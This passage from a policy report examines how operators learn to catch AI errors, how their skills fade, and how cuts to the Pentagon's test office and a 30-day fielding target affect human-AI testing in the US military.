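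The wrong diagnosis misled 74% of the students, with almost no difference between the groups. By then, all of them had experienced at least two missed alarms. They had apparently learned that the aid could miss a fault, but not that it could misdiagnose one.

An earlier experiment by the same group found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Some participants still followed wrong advice.

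| What people practised with | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| An aid that missed faults | Noticing the next missed fault | Rejecting a wrong diagnosis |
| An aid that gave wrong diagnoses | Checking later diagnoses | Watching for faults when there was no alarm |
| Varied engine and rudder failures | Landing with a new combination of these failures | Identifying a false airspeed reading |

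An intelligence analyst might learn just as narrowly. After seeing the vehicle-marking program miss several trucks, the analyst may search unmarked pictures carefully and still accept an ambulance that the program has marked as a missile launcher. A course for that analyst would need examples of both kinds of error.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reported more encouraging results from 88 students doing a similar task. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these students (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine (20.4%) of those who had not seen it fail before. With so few people following the wrong diagnosis in either group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

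Some of the students worked with the aid for two hours. Among those who had seen the early failure, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and checking stayed high throughout. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure, and did not take significantly longer to decide. This suggests that a failure in training need not make operators slow or permanently distrustful, although two hours is short compared with a deployment.

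Some students looked at the right readings without taking them in. Of the eleven who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Training people to open the right display is therefore not enough, and an instructor who relies on a log of opened displays will overestimate how carefully trainees checked. The instructor could ask trainees to say, before they open a display, what reading would prove the AI wrong, though neither Berlin experiment tested this.

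In the 2008 experiment, 74% of students followed the final wrong diagnosis, but only 20% did in 2010, even among those who had seen no earlier failure. One possible reason is that Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand. People who can do the task themselves can more easily see that an answer is wrong, which may also have helped the West Point cadets. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the admission test may not explain the gap.

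None of these experiments used a language model, which can fail in more ways than an aid with two functions. A targeting team might need practice with a summary that leaves out an analyst's note, a translation that reverses the meaning and a recommendation based on an old image. The students in Berlin could disprove a diagnosis by opening a few gauges, but someone checking a summary has to read the original documents. An exercise therefore needs to provide those documents and enough time to read them.

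### Skills that fade while the AI does the work

An operator who notices that the AI is wrong still has to do the job without it. In another simulator experiment, 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew with various parts of the automation switched off. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although few of them regularly practised flying without any automatic guidance.

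Their navigation was much worse. None of them still practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer, and when they had to, only one pilot completed the arrival and approach without a significant error. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing.

The researchers also gave the pilots a faulty altimeter and secretly disabled the warning system. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 compared the altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. All 16 would have passed a test that measured only whether they noticed the fault.

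Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills while a machine does the work, but it is only a correlation. The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown their whole careers without automation, so it cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost because of automation.

Research from 1971 found a similar pattern in people who had stopped flying altogether. After four months, they could still handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated. AI in command posts and intelligence cells mostly takes over mental work of this kind, so operators there may need frequent practice. They may not need expensive simulators, because some evidence suggests that ordinary computers are good enough to maintain mental skills.

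The amount of work the AI does also matters. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of the aids tested.

The 747 pilots had all learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, and the Berlin students had learned to find faults themselves before they used the aid. An operator who has used an AI from the first day of training has no earlier skill to fall back on. Armed forces could first teach the task without the AI and require trainees to pass a test before introducing it. Regular unaided practice would follow, probably more often than every four months, since some skills had already faded after four months in the 1971 research.

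This would take a lot of time. If 500 drone operators each spent two hours a month identifying tracks without the aid, the total would be 12,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of seven people. The practice should also vary. The Boeing 747 pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because their practice covered only a few familiar faults.

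### Military training in 2026

The US Marine Corps made Maven available to all its commands and organisations in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The wider licence took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise*). Giving someone an account is much quicker than teaching them when to doubt the software. A clerk who uses Maven to follow supplies could manage with a short course, but an officer who approves targets should practise with old records, conflicting sources and recommendations that are persuasive but wrong.

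Army officials also said in October that soldiers must learn the "new basics" of uncrewed systems (Stassis, 2026, *US soldiers must train on ‘new basics’ of unmanned systems, officials say*). For a drone with AI, these basics should include what the drone does when the AI is wrong as well as how to operate it when everything works.

Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks, treats AI agents somewhat like new staff. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command gives each agent the same work role as a human. Personnel watch the agents do routine tasks, and the agents check in with them daily. A board then decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all this work still had a human in the loop.

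Watching an agent every day is a form of training, but people who mostly see it succeed at routine tasks are much like the Berlin students whose aid worked perfectly during practice. The command could let staff practice on a copy of the agent that makes realistic mistakes, without adding errors to live networks.

An AI agent's speed makes its work harder to supervise. Eubank said that an agent could take two days to finish work that took an analytics support officer six months, or about 130 working days. If checking the work took a tenth as long as doing it, a person would need 13 days to check two days of the agent's output. Staff therefore have to learn which parts to check. An officer who no longer does the analysis may also gradually lose the skill to check it.

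CNA's *Addressing AI's Operational Challenges*, a 2021 paper from a nonprofit that does research for the US Navy, found that Navy strategy documents paid too little attention to the people who would work with AI. It said that such work might require "near-constant training" as the technology changed, which would make fading skills a bigger problem, and that the Navy often does not schedule training for when people will need the skills. The paper mainly raises questions and does not measure how much training crews need.

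CNA also expected junior personnel to take more "direction" from machines rather than from officers. Someone used to following orders may find it hard to refuse a machine's instruction, so exercises should let junior operators practise stopping the work and telling a superior that the AI is wrong.

The Army has used incidents like those of 2003 in Patriot training, which is a precedent for having crews rehearse a machine's known errors. The Berlin results suggest that such rehearsal protects crews better against similar errors than against new kinds.

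### Why training belongs in the test

The 2008 experiment shows how much a test result can depend on training. All the students had the same aid, warning and test, yet 80% of those with perfect practice sessions overlooked the first missed alarm, compared with 18% of the others. A tester might have rejected the aid after recruiting only the first group, or approved it after recruiting only the second.

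Test participants should therefore have the same training that crews in the field will have. If participants spend a week with the developers while ordinary crews get a two-hour online course, the results will be too optimistic. If crews will have a refresher every six months, some participants should take the test nearly six months after their last one.

Testers should record the hours of training, the version of the AI, the failures that trainees saw and the time since their last practice. They should also leave some kinds of failure out of the course, test operators on them, and report those results separately, because good results on rehearsed failures are weak evidence of how operators will handle new kinds.

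A test can also compare two courses. If practice with failures had as large an effect as in Berlin, about ten operators in each group would probably be enough to detect it. If it only reduced the share of operators who miss a first error from 40% to 20%, the test would need 82 in each group, as in the drone plan. Testers should also count how often operators reject correct advice, because a course that taught them to distrust all advice would do very well in a test containing only errors.

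### Retraining after an update

A model update can make good training obsolete. Suppose a course has taught drone operators to be suspicious of "bird" labels low over water, where the old model made most of its mistakes. If the new model is reliable there but mislabels drones as birds near buildings, the operators will spend their time checking the wrong tracks.

How much retraining operators need probably depends on how the AI's errors have changed. New examples of a familiar error may require only a short briefing with a few cases. A new kind of error calls for practice, because the Berlin students did not transfer what they had learned from one kind of error to the other. This would apply, for example, if the old model only mislabelled drones and the new one missed them altogether.

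Giving each of 500 operators one hour of practice after every model update would take 500 hours per update. Monthly updates would take 6,000 hours a year, not counting the time of instructors and the people who prepare the cases. The programme office could reduce this by combining small updates or by retraining only the operators whose tasks an update affects.

Engineers can supply the cases by running the old and new models on the same recorded tracks. In the earlier example, the new model got 200 tracks wrong that the old one had got right. Instructors could use a dozen of these in the course and leave the rest for the testers, who need errors that the operators have never seen.

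## Test staff, facilities and research funding

Testing and retraining crews every time an AI changes takes specialists, simulators and operators' time. The United States, whose record is the most public, has cut its independent test staff since 2025 while setting a 30-day target for fielding new AI models. Well-prepared testers could complete part of a human factors evaluation in 30 days, but not the parts that depend on months of use.

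### The research agenda of 2021

In 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked the National Academies to find the gaps in research on human-AI teams, and gave an 11-member committee nine months to do it. The resulting report, *Human-AI Teaming*, has 57 research objectives, which the National Academies sorted into near, mid and far term. Nine of them concern how to develop and test AI with its users:

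| Subject | What the committee wanted researchers to find out |
|---|---|
| Testing | How to evaluate a team at or beyond the limits of the AI, find the conditions in which the AI fails, and detect changes in its accuracy after fielding |
| Measures | Which measures of trust and of users' understanding are reliable, and how to measure a team's resilience and the AI's influence on people's decisions |
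| Testbeds | How to build test facilities in which researchers can swap data, algorithms and displays, and retest a system after it enters service |
| Upkeep | What skills and tools people need to maintain an AI and protect it from attack |
| Design | What to require of AI that does not behave consistently, and how to fit human factors work into fast programming cycles |

Training has its own chapter, but the committee warned that it "can never be a substitute for proper design and testing".

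The National Academies committee thought the Air Force should have maintenance staff for AI, as it does for aircraft. These staff would manage the data, keep checking whether the AI was still accurate and suited to its current use, and decide when to retrain it. Users would report strange behaviour to a central collection of incidents. The committee also suggested studying disaster management as a substitute for military operations when research needs real-world uncertainty.

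The committee also saw a danger that programmers who deliver software in cycles of a few weeks may never study the whole job, and may leave gaps in their tests that are expensive to fix later. One remedy is to add a cycle at the start for analysing users' work. In the Las Vegas sprints, programmers did some of this analysis by watching a crew for a day before writing software, but a day is enough to see only a few of the problems that battle managers face.

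AI has improved far more than the committee expected when it predicted that AI would remain poor at handling most new situations for the foreseeable future. Most of the committee's agenda still applies, because rarer failures are harder for testers to find. The agenda's 57 objectives are too many to fund at once, which is its main weakness as a plan. The Navy later wanted to narrow them to specific projects it could fund.

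### What has received money

Several programmes have covered parts of this agenda, but few have published their costs. DARPA paid for work on displays and pilots' trust, and the Air Force Research Laboratory offered companies about $216,000 for the July 2026 sprint. A nursing charity funded the nurse experiment.

The Department of War (2026) promised "substantial" funding for AI in the strategy it issued on 9 January. The strategy's seven leading projects include AI agents for battle management, better simulation, and access to leading AI models for three million military and civilian staff. None is mainly about testing human-AI teams, although the simulation project could produce simulators for such tests.

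Two of the strategy's funding rules could work against good evaluation. The first bases future spending mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects missions. Usage is a poor guide because a crew that accepts every recommendation without checking will use the AI heavily. Effects on missions are a better guide if they include harm from errors.

The other rule threatens the budgets of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. An exercise in which crews work both with and without AI should keep its budget, but purely manual exercises, which crews need to keep up their skills, might lose funding.

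### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks the armed services' testing and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office limited to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and its contractor support ended within seven days (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025).

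Counts of the office's staff before the cuts differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* cites a defence official's figure of 82 civilians and 12 military staff. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian posts, possibly because it omits directorates that the order abolished. The same table shows a partial recovery, from 30 posts in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026. Even compared with the lowest earlier count, the office has lost nearly half its civilian staff.

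Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. If all of that came from cutting 96 posts, from 126 to 30, each post would have cost over $3 million a year, so most of the saving must come from contractors and other spending. The order does not break the figure down.

The department gave two reasons for the cuts. The order describes some of the office's work as "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory", citing an internal review. DefenseScoop reported that Hegseth also wanted to ensure "that warfighters get what they need faster".

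The independent test office's work partly overlaps with the armed services' own operational tests. But a second opinion is useful when the first tester cannot force anyone to act, as with the gaps in Patriot training. Cutting paperwork that two offices both check would save resources without losing the independent judgement that the office exists to provide.

The argument for fielding systems quickly also has some support. Fielding Auto GCAS years earlier would probably have saved more pilots, although tests with pilots did not cause the delay in fielding it.

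Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying in a November 2025 speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Accepting more acquisition risk can be worthwhile when the danger is that a project wastes money or arrives late. This approach fails when a skipped test would have revealed that crews misunderstand a weapon, because the risk then moves from the programme office to the crew.

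### What the auditors found

According to GAO's review of the cuts, published on 30 June 2026, the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The staff responsible for individual programmes reported covering more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data because the cuts interrupted a support contract.

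That contract was with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which stores the Pentagon's raw test data. Its researchers also wrote some of the most detailed advice on testing human-machine teams.

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Defense News reports that some programmes had finished testing, some had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose from about two to nearly four by January 2026, though this is only a rough guide to workload because some posts are administrative.

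Some of the lost expertise matters particularly for AI. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and the remaining staff reported gaps in electronic warfare expertise. Testers need it to create realistic jamming and deception, which can make an AI give false output. But the office rebuilt its cyber and space teams faster than most others, and the cyber team could help test attacks on AI.

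The office's staff also feared that the armed services could avoid testing by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for developing and fielding equipment. Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase oversight of programmes using this route, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110.

Much of the evidence about workload and expertise comes from interviews with the office's own staff, who have an interest in opposing cuts. The staffing figures and the shorter list do not depend on staff opinions, but they show only a risk. They do not identify a system that reached troops with a fault the office would have found without the cuts. Such a case could take years to emerge and would be hard to identify if nobody had tested for the fault.

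The Pentagon lost 78,000 civilian employees in 2025 and did not consistently analyse the effects, according to Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026). It is therefore unclear how many of those employees were human factors specialists.

### The end of public test reports

The test office had long published unclassified annual reports on major weapons. By 31 July 2026 it had removed all of them from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The two lawmakers demanded an explanation and asked the Pentagon to restore the reports. Terrill (2026) reported the dispute at the end of August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

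The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of a classified or restricted report. Warren and Norcross argue that Congress also intended the public to see this version. Secrecy can be justified when a report would show an enemy how to fool a particular AI, but this is a weaker reason for removing unclassified reports that had been public for years.

POGO, a private watchdog group, has archived the old reports and oversight lists, so the loss of future reports may matter more. Without them, a company designing a new display may not learn that crews misunderstood a similar one, and researchers outside government have fewer military results to compare with civilian experiments.

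### The 30-day target and the board that can waive rules

In the January strategy, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange deliveries from AI companies so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. A company's ability to meet this schedule is to be a main criterion in future purchases. He argues that newer models are smarter and more robust, so crews should not have to use ones that are months or years old.

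The strategy also lists "test and evaluation and certification" as a possible obstacle to rapid fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

The board cannot waive testing that Congress requires, but it could apparently waive the duty to check whether users recognise unexpected behaviour, because that duty comes from a department manual. A waiver might be harmless for a tool that drafts routine emails, but it could remove the only formal requirement to find out whether crews notice the mistakes of a tool that recommends targets.

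The strategy still calls for evaluation, through continuous experiments in the field with feedback from operators "within days not years". Quick feedback readily reveals confusing displays and missing functions, but operators cannot report errors they have not noticed. They could report more errors if testers planted a few known ones in simulator sessions and told the operators afterwards which they had missed.

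Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whether this is true depends on the task. If a new model finds 5% more enemy launchers and makes no new kinds of error, waiting six months for it could lead to more deaths. But if it also starts to label ambulances as launchers, fielding it could cause more deaths than waiting. The department can tell which is the case only by comparing the new model's errors with the current model's, and how crews respond to each.

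### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 also calls for faster adoption, but gives testing a more positive role. It requires "rigorous" measures, including testing and evaluation, to ensure AI systems are reliable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside a system's intended operating conditions. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which for most military AI depends on a person noticing the problem.

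Three of its instructions could help human factors testers:

- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI.
- They had the same time to develop and implement a curriculum that covers AI's limitations as well as its uses.
- A plan for computing resources, due within 90 days, was to include a test range for national security AI if Congress provided the money.

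The memorandum does not require any of these test methods to include the people who will use the AI. The Pentagon is to work on them through the director of the National Security Agency, whose expertise is in communications intelligence and computer security. The resulting methods could be excellent at finding ways to break into a model but still not show whether an analyst would notice its mistakes. Some of the methods may also stay classified, which would protect them from enemies but make it harder for outside specialists to suggest improvements.

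### The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's objection

On 5 March 2026, HFES, the professional society behind the proposed HAISTE standard, urged Congress to ban AI from critical uses, including defence, unless it meets certain conditions. *The AI Danger In the Making* (HFES, 2026) calls for tests of whether the AI works accurately in its real setting, whether unexpected behaviour can be detected and corrected, and whether the people overseeing it can understand its decisions and respond to its errors. It also says the AI should show users its goals, current mode, how well it is performing and what it will do next.

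These conditions address failures that have happened. A display of the current mode and the next action might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown. The nurse experiment and the studies of automation also support testing how people respond to AI errors.

The society's case against AI itself is weaker. The society argues that AI is not intelligent or reliable enough for critical work, but some of the studies it cites tested models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models are much more capable. Its argument about people does not depend on that claim, because users can become less watchful as an AI improves.

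A ban would also need clearer limits. "Defense" could cover everything from office software to missiles, and the statement does not specify how much testing is enough. Applying the same ban to a supply clerk's chatbot and an air defence system would delay useful tools without making anyone much safer. HFES members do this testing for a living and would benefit from a law that required more of it, so their proposal should be examined carefully. The Pentagon's claims about redundant testing need similar scrutiny because it wants to move quickly.

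### What can fit into 30 days

In a day or two, engineers can run the old and new models on the same recorded cases and see which errors have changed. Testing people takes longer, and how much longer depends on what is ready when the new model arrives.

| Part of the evaluation | Can it fit into 30 days? |
|---|---|
| Comparing the old and new models' errors | Yes, if testers have recorded cases with known answers |
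| Finding confusing changes to a display | Yes, with a small group of users |
| Measuring routine performance with and without the AI | Yes, if crews and simulators are already booked |
| Measuring responses to a surprise error | Only with many simulators and operators |
| Testing whether training lasts | No, if refresher courses are months apart |
| Measuring the effects of months of reliance on attention and skill | No |

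The worked plan for the drone crew takes 41 working days with four simulator consoles, but 30 calendar days contain only about 21. With eight consoles, the sessions would take nearly all of those days, leaving no time to prepare cases or analyse results. With 16, they would take just over ten working days and leave about half the month for the other work. Testing 16 operators at once would also require more staff.

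Two changes would make the 30-day target easier to meet. The 30 days start when a model becomes public, so companies could give testers more time by sharing the model with them earlier. The department could also release a new model for low-risk work within 30 days and keep the old one in targeting or air defence until tests with crews are complete. The strategy's aim is a system that makes rapid deployment possible, which does not have to mean changing every crew's model at once.

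More money cannot speed up other parts of an evaluation. Nobody can learn in 30 days how a crew behaves after six months with an AI. If the department replaces the model every few months, a six-month study will always describe an old one. The study would still be useful, because a new model does not improve people's memory or attention. Testers can combine recent evidence about the model's errors with older evidence about how people come to rely on AI, then check the combination with a short test.

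### What adequate investment consists of

Human factors specialists have to be available before a new model arrives, because it takes time to learn a crew's job, write realistic cases and train the staff who run the test. Congress provided $10.6 million for independent oversight of roughly 110 faster programmes, or about $96,000 each. This is one of the few public figures for the cost of such oversight, and it excludes the cost of the tests themselves. The armed services also need people to maintain AI after it is fielded, as the National Academies committee recommended.

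Crews' time may be harder to get than money. The drone plan needs 1,312 operator-hours for one test. Even if commanders add the surprise errors to existing training, they have to schedule the testing months ahead and protect some of that time when other duties become urgent.

Simulators also need enough consoles, current software and permission to handle classified data. GAO found that the test office's staff had lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. The proposed AI test range would help if it had room for crews. If it were built only to test models, each programme would have to find its own simulator.

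Data on failures are most useful when programmes share them. If an Army crew learns that an AI misreads a certain decoy, Navy and Air Force crews who use the same model should be able to practise with that example. The Pentagon could keep the details in a classified collection and publish an unclassified summary. GAO has asked whether the department needs its own store of test data to avoid depending on a contractor. Such a store should include what the crew saw and did, because a record of the AI's mistake alone would not show why nobody caught it.

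Long-term research should follow the same crews for a year or more, through several versions of an AI, and test them periodically with surprise errors and with the AI switched off. No single programme office has much reason to pay for this, since the results would arrive after its own decisions and would benefit every other programme equally. A central source such as DARPA or the service laboratories would have to fund the research, and commit to it for longer than any one model lasts. Under the June memorandum, agencies are to give priority to research on reliable and controllable AI, but that work also depends on Congress funding it.
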